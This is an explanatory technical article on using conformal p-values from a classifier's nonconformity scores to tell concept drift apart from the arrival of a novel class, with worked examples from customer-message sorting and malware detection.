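# Telling concept drift from the arrival of a new class by monitoring a classifier's p-values

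## Two kinds of change and the p-value that tracks them

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. It learns the classes and what each looks like from examples that people have labelled. After deployment, these classes may start to look different over time, which is called concept drift, or inputs may start to arrive from a novel class, one absent from the training examples. In both cases the classifier still labels every input, but more of its labels tend to be wrong.

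A conformal p-value measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a single input fits data from before deployment. A small value means a poor fit. *Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) used such p-values to detect drift in malware classifiers. Concept drift and a novel class may also affect the p-values differently over time, which would let us tell them apart before the true labels are available.

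Suppose an online shop receives 1,000 customer messages a day and uses a classifier to sort them into delivery, billing and returns. Before launch, the staff labelled another 1,000 messages and kept them out of the training data. The shop ranks each new message against this reference set, which many papers call the calibration set.

### Why the two changes need different responses

To count errors promptly, the shop needs true labels, but these come late or never because a person has to read each message. *Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day. At that rate, the shop would check 8% of its messages.

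Label delay matters as well as volume. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, note that in a deployed system any figure that needs labels, such as accuracy, lags by the label delay, while a figure that needs only the inputs is up to date. With a delay of 30 days, the shop's latest accuracy figure is a month old and 30,000 later predictions have not been checked. For malware, Jordaney (2019), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Evolving Threats*, notes that the loss of accuracy shows only after analysts have verified the samples by hand, which is too late to stop the threat. Oliveira, Paiva and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification*, rank late labels as the least studied of six problems with data streams, and *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) criticises drift methods for assuming that labels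 arrive at once. A p-value needs no true label for the new input, so it stays up to date.

When the known classes have drifted, the remedy is to label some recent messages with the three existing labels and retrain. A novel class takes more work, because someone has to read the odd messages, find out what they have in common, collect enough examples and add a fourth class. If the shop mistakes a new topic, such as a product recall, for drift, the labellers must force those messages into returns or billing, and the classifier learns the mistake. If it mistakes a change in customers' wording for a new topic, it uses up its 80 labels a day on a search that finds nothing. Malware analysts face the same problem. According to *Going Proactive and Explanatory Against Malware Concept Drift* (2024), static models cannot handle unseen families, and the usual response is to have analysts label the drifting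 samples and then retrain.

Sometimes neither remedy is right. When a faulty feed garbles the inputs, retraining fits the model to the fault, so Sadeghian and colleagues prefer to alert a person or roll back to an earlier model. Their tests on 13 data streams only partly support choosing among responses this carefully. When the cost of retraining was low, policies that retrained freely did best. The three-way policy beat all three of triggered retraining, periodic retraining and inaction on four streams, but only within a certain range of higher costs. Even at low cost, retraining helps less with a novel class, because retraining on the old list of labels does not add the missing one.

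### Kinds of shift, and their speed

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(x), while the right label y for each input x stays the same. For example, the shop's customers might switch from laptops to phones and write shorter messages, but a short complaint about a late parcel still belongs under delivery. Label shift is a change in the shares of the known classes, P(y), while each class looks the same as before. After Christmas, the shop gets far more return requests, but customers word them the same way. Concept shift is a change in the right label for a given kind of input, P(y | x). If the shop moves refunds from the billing team to the returns team, a question about a missing refund now belongs under returns.

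All of these are concept drift in the broad sense, a change over time in the data of the classes the classifier already knows. A novel class appears when the shop recalls a faulty kettle and customers write to ask whether theirs is safe, because none of the three labels is right for these messages.

Label shift is easy to mistake for a failing model. Suppose the classifier is right on 99% of delivery and billing messages but on only 80% of returns. When returns rise from 10% to 40% of the messages, accuracy falls from 97.1% to 91.4%, although the classifier handles each class as well as before. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) warns that detectors based on the error rate can raise an alarm even when only the class proportions have changed. Real changes also combine different kinds of shift, and Barbero and colleagues consider it extremely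 difficult to work out how much error each kind contributes.

Whether a change counts as a novel class depends on the classifier's list of labels. A new malware family is a novel class for a classifier that sorts malware by family, but it is drift within "malicious" for one whose only labels are "malicious" and "benign".

The literature has no settled names for these changes. Security papers tend to call all of them concept drift, and Barbero and colleagues acknowledge this custom and follow it. In *CADE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues divide concept drift into Type A, the introduction of a new class, and Type B, evolution within a class. Another security paper, *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), distinguishes data drift, where familiar behaviours only change in frequency, from concept drift, where the behaviours themselves change. Papers on data streams,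 such as that of Oliveira and colleagues, call the emergence of new classes "concept evolution". *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* (2026) treats drift detection and the recognition of novel inputs as separate tasks, on streams that contain both.

Stream-mining papers also distinguish real from virtual drift. *Neighborhood density estimation using space-partitioning based hashing schemes* (2025) gives the example of a person reading news: the drift is real if the reader's interests change while the articles stay the same, and virtual if the articles change while the interests stay the same. The distinction matters in practice because, according to *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026), detecting changes in P(y | x) typically requires labels, while changes in P(x) can be detected without them.

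*Concept Drift Detection from Multi-Class Imbalanced Data Streams* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2021) calls drift sudden when a new distribution replaces the old one at once, and incremental when the data pass through intermediate stages. In gradual drift, the inputs alternate between old and new, and the old ones become rarer over time. Drift can also recur, as the shop's Christmas traffic does every year, and it can be local, affecting only some of the classes. Both drift and the arrival of a new class can happen at any speed. The kettle recall may bring hundreds of messages on the first morning or three a day for months, and a redesigned contact form can alter the look of delivery messages overnight. The speed at which the p-values change therefore doesn't prove which kind of change occurred.

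### From a score to a p-value

A nonconformity score measures how strange an input is relative to earlier examples, with higher scores meaning stranger inputs. For example, the score can be 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigns to a class, or the distance from the input to the centre of the class. The p-value depends only on the order of the scores, so any rescaling that preserves the order leaves it unchanged.

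For a new input with score s and a reference set of n scores, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define the conformal p-value as

p = (1 + number of reference scores ≥ s) / (n + 1).

The 1 in the numerator counts the new input itself. Suppose the nine reference scores are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41 and 0.63. If a new message scores 0.35, two reference scores are at least as high, so p = (1 + 2) / (9 + 1) = 0.3. A score of 0.90 is higher than all nine, so p = 1/10, which is the lowest value possible with nine reference scores, however strange the message. A score of 0.01 is lower than all nine, so p = 10/10 = 1.

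The p-value tests a null hypothesis, a default assumption that stands until the data count against it. Here, the assumption is that the input belongs, either with the reference data as a whole or with one class. Jordaney words it this way. Barbero and colleagues instead use "does not belong" as the null hypothesis and accept an input when its p-value is high enough. Both wordings lead to the same decisions, but "belongs" fits the theory because the p-value has a known distribution only under that hypothesis. Barbero and colleagues' formula also leaves out the 1s added to the numerator and denominator. It therefore gives the message that scores 0.90 a p-value of 0/9 = 0, which looks like proof of a misfit, even though an ordinary message outranks nine others one time in ten.

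That one-in-ten probability follows from exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the data is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled pack, even though they are not independent. If nothing has changed, the nine reference messages and the new one are exchangeable, so the new one is equally likely to have any rank from strangest to least strange. If no two scores tie, its p-value then takes each of the values 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1 with probability 1/10. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) derives the validity of conformal prediction from this uniformity of ranks.

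The argument doesn't require a good classifier. Even a useless score yields uniform p-values while the data stay the same, though it also yields them when the data change. The reference messages, however, must not have been used in training. Otherwise they would tend to look more familiar than new messages of the same kind, and the new p-values would be too low.

These p-values still move in steps of 1/(n + 1), and ties push them upwards. Random tie-breaking removes both defects. Draw a random number u, uniform between 0 and 1, and set

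p = (number of reference scores > s + u × (1 + number of reference scores = s)) / (n + 1).

The message that scored 0.35 now gets (2 + u)/10, a random value between 0.2 and 0.3. A message that scores 0.30, tied with one reference message, gets (2 + 2u)/10, which lies between 0.2 and 0.4. Each block of tied scores thus covers a part of the interval whose width equals the probability of landing in that block. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the probability of p ≤ t is then exactly t for every t between 0 and 1, and *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* (2026) relies on the same property. The drawback is that one message can get different p-values on two runs. With 1,000 reference scores and no ties, they differ by less than 0.001.

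On a day when nothing has changed, the shop should expect about 50 of its 1,000 messages to have a p-value of 0.05 or less, and about 10 to have one of 0.01 or less. Evidence of change is a lasting departure of the p-values from a uniform distribution. A test martingale, the running wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed, can turn that departure into an alarm.

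The figure of 50 is an average over possible reference sets, but the shop has only one. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022) warn in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that an unlucky reference set can make the p-values systematically wrong. They also prove that two p-values with the same reference set have a correlation of 1/(n + 2) when the inputs belong and no scores tie. For the shop, this correlation is 1/1002, which is negligible for one pair of messages, but a day has almost half a million pairs. Together, their correlations double the variance of the daily count, raising its standard deviation from 7 to nearly 10. Averaging over a week does not remove the extra spread, because the reference set is the same every day.

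### A p-value for each class

A score can also depend on a candidate label, so that each message has separate p-values for delivery, billing and returns. The shop can rank each score against the whole reference set or only against reference messages from that class. Ranking within the class helps to locate a drift that affects only some classes, but makes the p-values coarser. If 100 of the 1,000 reference messages are returns, no p-value for returns can fall below 1/101, or about 0.01, without random tie-breaking.

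Credibility is the p-value for the class that the classifier predicted. Confidence is 1 minus the highest p-value among the other classes. In a two-class example from Barbero and colleagues, the p-values are 0.32 and 0.08. If the classifier predicts the class with 0.32, credibility is 0.32 and confidence is 0.92. Standard conformal prediction defines credibility as the largest p-value, regardless of the classifier's prediction, so the two definitions agree whenever the predicted class has the largest p-value.

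High confidence shows only that the other classes fit poorly, so the predicted class may still be wrong. For example, a message with a p-value of 0.02 for the predicted class and 0.01 for every other class has a confidence of 0.99, though it fits none of them. Jordaney therefore reads confidence together with credibility. High credibility with low confidence means the input fits several classes, and low credibility with high confidence means it fits none. If both are low, the predicted class fits poorly while some other class fits well, so the classifier's prediction conflicts with the p-values.

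Uniformity is guaranteed only for the p-value of the true class, but credibility is the p-value of the predicted class. To keep credibility uniform while nothing changes, the shop has to score and group the reference messages by their predicted labels too.

The class probabilities that most classifiers already compute are less suited than p-values to detecting a new class, because they sum to 1 over the known classes and leave no share for "none of these". Jordaney gives a two-class example in which an input belongs to neither class. If the classifier computes a probability near 0 for one class, the other probability must be near 1. P-values have no fixed sum, since each is computed by comparing the input with earlier examples, so all of them can be low at once. Jordaney tested this by leaving one malware family, Tracur, out of a classifier's training data. The p-values of the Tracur samples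 were all close to zero, while some of their class probabilities exceeded 0.5.

A p-value can expose a misfit even when the score comes from the classifier's own probabilities. Suppose only 10 of the shop's 1,000 reference messages had a top probability of 0.7 or less. A message about the kettle recall that gets 0.7 for returns then has a credibility of 11/1001, about 0.01. But if the classifier gives the same message 0.999 for returns, its score is low and its credibility high, so the p-value doesn't reveal the mistake. Yang and colleagues say more generally that the method depends heavily on a good measure of dissimilarity, and that an arbitrary one can perform badly, especially when the inputs have many features.

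## What each change does to the p-values over time

A single low p-value shows that a message is a poor fit, but not why. To tell concept drift from a novel class, the shop has to follow the p-values of many messages in the order they arrive. Jordaney and colleagues suggested in their work on Transcend that the two changes affect p-values differently. According to Jordaney's later thesis, the p-values for all classes fall gradually if the data change gradually, but are close to zero immediately if samples come from a class the classifier has never seen.

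"All classes" refers to the candidate labels of a single sample. As customers' wording drifts, a delivery message fits the delivery label a little less well each month and fits the billing and returns labels no better than before. A question about the recalled kettle fits none of the three labels on the first morning.

According to the same account, gradual change also ends with p-values very close to zero. Someone who first checks the p-values after a year of drift may see the same values that a new class produces on its first day. Only the way the p-values fell over time can distinguish the two, so telling them apart requires records from before and during the change.

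### The Tracur experiment

Jordaney's evidence for the unknown class comes from a test that left one malware family, Tracur, out of training. The samples come from a public set of malicious Windows files, in eight families, that Microsoft released for a classification contest. The classifier combines many decision trees, and the nonconformity score for a family was minus the probability the classifier assigned to that family.

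The classifier had to assign each Tracur sample to one of the seven known families. It labelled 358 of them Vundo, 140 Kelihos_ver1, 6 Kelihos_ver3 and 5 Lollipop. These counts add up to 509, although the dataset contains 751 Tracur samples. Almost 98% of the 509 went to Vundo and Kelihos_ver1, the two smallest families in the data, with 475 and 398 samples. The Tracur samples had p-values near zero for every family, whereas each sample from the seven known families had a high p-value only for its own family.

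This snapshot shows where the p-values of an unseen family lie. It has no time axis, so it can't show them dropping, whether "at once" or gradually. It also doesn't include a drifting family for comparison.

Jordaney's evidence for the gradual decline is a test on Android apps, which is also a snapshot. The classifier learned from apps collected between 2010 and 2012, and Jordaney tested it on 9,000 apps from a collection that runs to 2014. It recognised 4,498 of the 4,500 benign apps but only 1,610 of the 4,500 malicious ones. The malicious apps had very low p-values for both labels, whether or not the classifier got them right, while the benign apps it recognised kept high ones. Jordaney pooled the test apps from all years, so the results can't show a month-to-month decline. The test does support the claim that drift can end with p-values near zero. This is inconvenient because the p-values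 of the drifted Android malware look much like those of Tracur.

### Deriving the expected traces

Without a measured time series, we can still work out from simple assumptions what the traces should look like. In the baseline case, nothing in the stream changes, so the p-values are uniform and their daily average stays around 0.5. In the ideal case, where the comparison set grows with each input, they also behave like independent draws, as *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes. For the shop, with 1,000 messages a day and a fixed reference set of 1,000, the daily average varies around a fixed level with a standard deviation of about 0.009. That level may itself be about 0.009 away from 0.5, because the shop may have drawn an unrepresentative reference set.

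To model drift, suppose the reference scores follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and drift adds the same amount d to every new message's score. Let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If the reference set is large, a message with score z has p-value Φ(−z), the share of reference scores above z.

After the drift, a message's score is Z + d, where Z is standard normal. Its p-value is the probability that a fresh reference score W exceeds Z + d. Averaged over all messages, this is the probability that W − Z exceeds d. The difference W − Z is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation √2, so

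mean p = Φ(−d/√2).

The share of very low p-values follows more directly. A p-value of 0.05 or less requires a score of at least 1.645, which only 5% of the reference scores reach. The probability that Z + d reaches it is

share of p ≤ 0.05 = Φ(d − 1.645).

With d = 1, the p-values average 0.24 and 26% of them are at or below 0.05. With d = 3, they average 0.02 and 91% are at or below 0.05, which agrees with Jordaney's remark about where drift ends. A negative d means that messages have become more typical, which raises the p-values. For example, if the shop's new contact form makes customers choose from standard phrases, the average may rise above 0.5 even though the data have changed.

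For a novel class, let s be its share of the traffic. Suppose that its messages have p-values of practically zero, as the Tracur samples did, and that the p-values of all other messages stay uniform. The new messages then contribute nothing to the average, and all of them count as low, so

mean p = (1 − s)/2 and share of p ≤ 0.05 = s + 0.05(1 − s).

If 10% of the messages are about the kettle recall, the average p-value falls to 0.45 and the share of low p-values rises to 14.5%. The average can approach zero only if the new class makes up nearly all the messages. Jordaney's "close to zero" describes the p-values of the new messages alone, which the shop cannot yet separate from the ordinary ones.

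### Equal averages, different histograms

The two sets of formulas allow a direct comparison. A drift of d = 0.5 lowers the average p-value to Φ(−0.354) = 0.3618. A novel class lowers it to the same value if (1 − s)/2 = 0.3618, which gives s = 0.276. A shop that plotted only the daily average could not tell these two changes apart. Sorted by size, however, the p-values of 1,000 messages would differ a good deal:

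| p-value | No change | Drift, d = 0.5 | Novel class, s = 0.276 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 | 50 | 126 | 313 |
| 0.05 to 0.40 | 350 | 471 | 253 |
| 0.40 to 0.90 | 500 | 365 | 362 |
| above 0.90 | 100 | 37 | 72 |

With the novel class, 31.3% of the p-values are at or below 0.05, compared with 12.6% under drift, and 7.2% exceed 0.9, compared with 3.7% under drift. The band from 0.05 to 0.40 perhaps distinguishes the two changes best, because they shift its count in opposite directions. Drift lowers every message's p-value slightly, so moderately low p-values become more common. Messages from a novel class replace ordinary ones, so all p-values except the lowest become rarer in equal proportion.

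In a histogram of the p-values, drift produces a slope, while the novel class produces a spike at zero and leaves the rest flat. Compared with an unchanged stream, drift multiplies the frequency of each p-value by exp(dz − d²/2), where z is the score with that p-value. For d = 0.5, this factor is 2.0 at p = 0.05, 1 at about p = 0.40 and less than 0.5 at p = 0.9.

Chance is unlikely to hide the difference between 126 and 313. If we include the variation in both the day's messages and the reference set, the number of p-values at or below 0.05 has a standard deviation of about 17 under drift and 16 with the novel class, less than a tenth of the gap. Smaller changes are harder to detect. A drift of d = 0.1 and a novel class with 5.6% of the traffic both lower the average p-value to 0.47, only about two standard deviations below 0.5. But the expected counts at or below 0.05 are 61 and 104, with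 standard deviations of about 11, so one day would usually still be enough to tell them apart.

The same contrast is the basis of a method that Shang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *Novelty-aware concept drift detection for neural networks*, propose for separating drift from novelty. Their score is a distance computed inside a neural network. If one drops the highest distances from a batch of new data, they argue, the rest should match the training data under novelty but not under drift. Their illustration of drift uses normal scores whose mean moves from 0 to 0.5, the same shift as in the table. When they sort the scores, the drifted ones are higher over the whole range, while the scores with novelty follow the training curve and then bend sharply upwards at the high end. (The parameters printed for the novelty case do not fit this picture, since they shift the majority of the scores as well and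 place the novel ones at a mean of only 0.2.)

Real data may break the assumptions behind these calculations. Drift may spread the scores out instead of shifting them. If their standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.5 while the mean stays at 0, the average p-value remains 0.5, but 13.6% of the p-values fall at or below 0.05 and 19.6% exceed 0.9. The histogram is then high at both ends, which fits neither column of the table. A new class may also resemble a known one, so that its p-values are not near zero. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) studies new classes that overlap with existing ones and finds that the overall distribution changes very subtly in one of its datasets.

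### Four traces and their look-alikes

Both kinds of change can also be fast or slow, so in the next table the shop's stream changes either overnight or over ten days. When the new class spreads slowly, its share of traffic each day is set to produce the same daily average p-values as the slow drift.

| Change | Average p-value | Share at or below 0.05 | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden drift: d = 0.5 from day 1 | 0.36 from day 1 | 13% from day 1 | A slope that appears overnight and then stays the same |
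| Slow drift: d grows by 0.1 a day | 0.47 on day 1, 0.36 on day 5, 0.24 on day 10 | 6%, 13%, 26% | A slope that gets steeper every day |
| Sudden novel class: 28% of messages from day 1 | 0.36 from day 1 | 31% from day 1 | A spike at zero that appears overnight, with a flat remainder |
| Slow novel class: 6% of messages on day 1, 28% on day 5, 52% on day 10 | 0.47 on day 1, 0.36 on day 5, 0.24 on day 10 | 10%, 31%, 54% | A spike at zero that grows every day while the flat remainder shrinks |

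The column of averages shows only two patterns for the four changes. A new topic that spreads slowly lowers the average day after day, as slow drift does, and sudden drift lowers it overnight, as a new topic that breaks suddenly does. Jordaney's rule, applied to the average, would get both cases wrong, because it works only if drift is slow and new classes arrive quickly. Some new classes arrive too slowly to show in the average. If the kettle recall brings three messages a day, the average falls by 0.0015, a sixth of its ordinary daily variation. The count of p-values at or below 0.05 rises by about three, less than the shift an unlucky reference set can cause.

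The histogram is a better guide than the average, but it shows only whether the p-values of all the shop's messages moved a little or those of some messages moved a lot. It doesn't show whether a new class caused the change. For example, suppose a factory sorts parts using pictures from four cameras, each of which takes 250 of the 1,000 pictures a day. A technician replaces one camera with a model that has a different colour balance, and all its pictures get p-values near zero. The average drops to 0.375 overnight, and about 288 pictures have p-values at or below 0.05. The p-values from the other three cameras still form a flat histogram. A new kind of part that made up a quarter of production would give the same figures, but here no new part has appeared and the right label for each part is the same as before. Retraining on pictures from the new camera, or adjusting its colours, would solve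 the problem.

Drift within one class can have the same effect. If customers start writing all their returns requests in a new style and returns make up 10% of the traffic, the histogram has a spike containing 10% of the p-values and is flat elsewhere, just as if a new topic had arrived.

Slow drift also looks like a new class when it is gradual in the stream-mining sense, meaning that old and new kinds of input occur side by side. Suppose the shop's customers switch one by one from an old app to a new one that produces very different messages. On any day, customers who have switched send messages with p-values near zero, while the others send messages with uniform p-values. The average p-value is again (1 − s)/2, where s is the share of customers who have switched, so it falls just as it would if a new class were slowly spreading. The steady decline that Jordaney describes as gradual comes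 from what stream mining calls incremental drift.

Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, count both new classes and changes to existing classes as drift. For a classifier that separates cats from dogs, their monitor reacts both to pictures of rabbits and to altered pictures of cats and dogs. After an alarm, the system displays up to ten of the most unusual inputs, and the user looks at them to see whether there is a new class, a change in handwriting or a change in image resolution.

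*Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) suggests that refining the old model is likely best after small abrupt drift, whereas abandoning it and starting afresh might be best after large abrupt drift. If the average p-value fell to 0.36 overnight because of a recall, and the shop mistook this for large abrupt drift and started afresh, it would discard a classifier that still handles the other 72% of the messages as well as before.

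### Published time series

No published time series appears to track one classifier's p-values through both drift in its known classes and the arrival of a new class, but several come close enough to test parts of the account.

Ackerman and colleagues again provide the clearest series for a new class. They trained a classifier on handwritten digits with one digit left out, then built sequences of 2,000 predictions in 100 batches of 20. The missing digit could appear from batch 51 on. In the sudden scenarios, it immediately made up 25%, 50% or 100% of the images. In the slower ones, its share rose by 5 percentage points every batch or every three batches. At the slowest rate, each of the first three batches contained one new image. They tracked the classifier's confidence in its predicted digit, repeated each scenario 50 times for each of eight digits, and measured how many batches passed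 before an alarm.

Slow arrivals took longest to detect, and a sudden arrival at 25% took longer than one at 100%. Both results agree with the formulas, in which the size of the drop depends on the share s. The experiments also weaken the assumption that new inputs look strange, because the classifier was sometimes more confident about the unseen digit than about the known ones. Although they show that a new class can arrive slowly, they include no drifting digits, so they cannot show how its trace differs from that of slow drift.

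*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) follows an image classifier for vehicles in which new subtypes start to appear at time 3,501. It tracks calibration, the agreement between the stated probabilities and the actual outcomes, with four control charts, each sensitive to a different kind of miscalibration. Two of the four detected the change. The choice of chart also matters when monitoring p-values, because a chart of the average and a chart of the lowest p-values are sensitive to different changes.

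For drift alone, *What Changed?* (2026) uses the INSECTS data stream, in which the changes have recorded dates and follow a temperature cycle. Three of its segments resemble one another because the same conditions return. P-values measured against the earliest of these segments should therefore fall when the temperature changes and recover when it changes back. But recovery does not prove that a change was drift, because a new class can also disappear. In two of Ackerman and colleagues' scenarios, the new digit disappears after 15 batches, and messages about a recall also eventually stop.

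Time series from real malware tend to mix the two changes. *Measuring the speed of the Red Queen's Race* uses changes in a model's confidence to study how fast malware has evolved since January 2017, and Barbero and colleagues track the monthly share of Android apps that are rejected. New families and altered versions of old ones can both contribute to such a curve.

In *FIRCE*, the closest match in method, Barrett, Li and colleagues (2026) compute conformal p-values for successive chunks of network traffic. They recorded ten household devices for eight hours each while launching attacks at fixed intervals. The training recordings contain four kinds of flooding attack, and the drift recordings add a fifth, a tool called HULK. What they call drift is therefore at least partly the arrival of a new kind of attack. However, their classifier's only labels are "benign" and "attack", so for that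 classifier the change counts as drift within "attack".

Their system also changes the p-values it produces. It keeps a reference set of recent traffic, and when it detects drift, it retrains the classifier and recalculates the reference scores. It then compares new inputs with data that already contain the change, so the p-values move back towards a uniform distribution. A moving reference set can hide slow drift even without retraining. If the shop compared each day's messages with those of the day before, a drift of 0.1 a day would give an average p-value of 0.47 every day, without the steady decline that is Jordaney's only evidence for slow drift.

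Only *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* includes both changes in the same stream, at known times. Its synthetic streams contain 40,000 inputs in 200 chunks, with up to four drifts and three to seven new classes in the drift-detection tests. It uses the errors of an autoencoder instead of p-values. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild its inputs, and it rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly. In streams with two drifts and five new classes, the detectors found the drifts more easily than the new classes, and they found new classes more easily when these made up 30% of a chunk rather than 10%.

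The formulas suggest why. A new class with 10% of the traffic lowers the average p-value by 0.05, no more than a drift of d = 0.18 would. The paper's detector compares random samples of 30 errors, each containing only about three inputs from a class with a 10% share. The paper counts a new class as a kind of drift when it scores the alarms, so the user cannot tell from an alarm alone which change took place.

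All the drifts in these streams are sudden. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* concentrates on abrupt and gradual drift and leaves out incremental drift. Neither includes the slow, continuous change for which Jordaney's rule predicts a distinctive path in the p-values.

Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues released suitable data in *BODMAS*, a collection of Windows malware in which each sample has a date and a carefully checked family label. They released it because they found that existing collections lacked one or the other. A researcher could train a classifier on the families in the earliest months, then plot the later p-values separately for those families and for families that first appear afterwards.

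## Choosing the score and the reference data

Anyone who plots such traces must first choose a score, which decides whether the p-values move at all when something changes.

### Five common scores

Barbero and colleagues match scores to types of classifier. A classifier that picks the nearest class centre can use the distance to that centre. A nearest-neighbour classifier can use the share of the closest labelled examples that belong to other classes. A random forest can use the share of its decision trees that vote for another class. Any classifier that computes probabilities can use minus the probability of the class. A support vector machine, which draws a boundary between two classes, can use minus the distance from that boundary, so inputs close to it count as strange.

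P-values depend only on the order of the scores, so some of these choices are equivalent. For example, logistic regression turns the distance from a straight boundary into a probability that increases with that distance, so both scores give identical p-values. Barbero and colleagues conclude that the formula for the distance matters much less than what the input is compared with, such as a class centre.

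### A new class far from the boundary

Suppose the shop's classifier has only two classes, delivery and billing, and represents each message by two numbers, x and y. Delivery messages cluster around (−2, 0) and billing messages around (2, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The best boundary is the line x = 0. The reference set holds 500 messages of each class.

When the classifier labels a message as billing, the p-value from the boundary distance is the share of billing reference messages whose x is no larger than the message's, or about Φ(x − 2). The p-value from the centre distance is the share of billing reference messages at least as far from the billing centre as the message is. For a message at distance r, this is about exp(−r²/2), but it cannot fall below 1/501, or about 0.002.

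| Message | Position | p-value from boundary distance | p-value from centre distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary billing message | (2, 1) | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Billing message near the boundary | (0.5, 0) | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| Recall message beyond billing | (6, 0) | 1.00 | 0.002 |
| Recall message off to one side | (2, 8) | 0.50 | 0.002 |

The classifier labels both recall messages billing. The centre distance gives them the lowest possible p-value, while the boundary distance makes one look like an ordinary billing message and the other like a perfect one. If the recall messages spread around (2, 8) as billing messages do around (2, 0), their boundary-distance p-values have the same distribution as those of billing messages, and no alarm based on these p-values can detect the new class. Recall messages around (6, 0) raise the average p-value, as if the messages fitted better than before. If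 they make up 10% of the traffic, the average rises from 0.50 to 0.55 and the daily count of p-values at or below 0.05 falls from 50 to 45.

Forest votes and the share of neighbours from other classes have the same weakness. These scores measure doubt between the known classes, and a message can be far from both classes without being between them. For example, the nearest neighbours of a message at (6, 0) are all billing messages, and a tree that splits the data near x = 0 treats all messages to the right of the split alike. These scores also produce many ties. A forest of 100 trees can give only 101 different scores, and on an easy task most reference messages may share the lowest one.

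*Distance Learner* (2022) shows the same effect in trained networks. A standard classifier assigned each point far from every class to one of the classes with a confidence of about 1, whereas a network trained to predict the distance to each class marked such points as belonging to none.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, measured how often this happens with images. They tested 14 networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and set each cut-off to accept 95% of images from known classes, equivalent to flagging p-values of 0.05 or less. With scores based on the network's outputs, such as its top probability, more than 60% of the unfamiliar images were accepted on average.

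### Distances can fail too

A class centre is a poor summary of a class with several clusters. If half of the returns messages are about wrong sizes and half about broken goods, the centre may lie in an empty region between them, and a new topic that lands there gets a high p-value. Using the distance to the nearest reference messages as the score avoids this problem. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that this distance requires no assumptions about the shape of the data, unlike the usual centre-based distance.

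Neither distance helps if the features leave out what makes the new class different. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, so its training didn't require features that distinguish dogs from cats. When they tested it on dogs, a centre-based distance computed on the network's internal features ranked a random dog as stranger than a random image from the known classes only 53.7% of the time; guessing would give 50%.

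Results on Android malware are further evidence against using distances from class centres. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, compared sixteen confidence scores on apps from 2021 to 2024. CADE, the method of Yang, Guo and colleagues, assumes that errors lie far from the class centres, but its errors were concentrated at distances typical of the training data. This result concerns errors in general, and malware disguised as a benign app would produce it without any new family. Rejecting doubtful inputs raised accuracy for all four conformal set-ups tested and lowered it for most of the other classifiers.

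Boundary distances can work better inside a neural network than in the two-number example. *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (2023) uses the smallest change to a network's internal features that would switch its decision to another class. This works if unfamiliar images land closer to the boundaries than familiar ones, which depends on the features the network has learned.

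Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that no score was best everywhere. Simple scores based on probabilities were best at spotting errors on known classes. In convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes were best at detecting unfamiliar images that resembled the known ones. Scores based on the geometry of the features, including the boundary detector just described, became more competitive as the images grew more different. Other scores did best in fine-tuned vision transformers, a newer type of network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier could also predict a shortlist of good scores for a new network from eight measurements on its training data, without any unfamiliar images.

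An obvious response is to combine scores. *Enhancing Deployment-Time Predictive Model Robustness for Code Analysis and Optimization* (2025) presents PROM, which takes a majority vote among four. In tests on 13 models for tasks such as finding bugs in code, the vote outperformed each single score. It caught 96% of the wrong predictions and rejected 14% of the correct ones. But PROM computes all four default scores from the class probabilities, so the vote alone does not solve the problem of the message at (6, 0).

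*Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (2025) takes its score from the uncertainty of several neural networks trained for the same task. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty is about which known label is right, and that it shrinks as the training data grow, even though new classes remain just as possible. They also added a centre distance to a probability score and found no consistent gain. It therefore seems better for the shop to keep two separate p-values, one from the output probability and one from a distance. A fall in only the probability p-value suggests that messages lie between known classes, while a fall in only the distance p-value suggests that they are unlike any known class.

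### Which p-value to record

Of each message's three p-values, the shop can record the one for the predicted class (credibility), the highest, or all three.

Credibility assesses the decision the shop acts on, but it can't distinguish a message that fits no class from one the classifier has mislabelled. Suppose an ordinary delivery message has p-values of 0.60 for delivery, 0.02 for billing and 0.01 for returns, and the classifier chooses billing. Its credibility is 0.02, the p-value for billing. A question about the recalled kettle, which fits none of the three classes, could have the same credibility.

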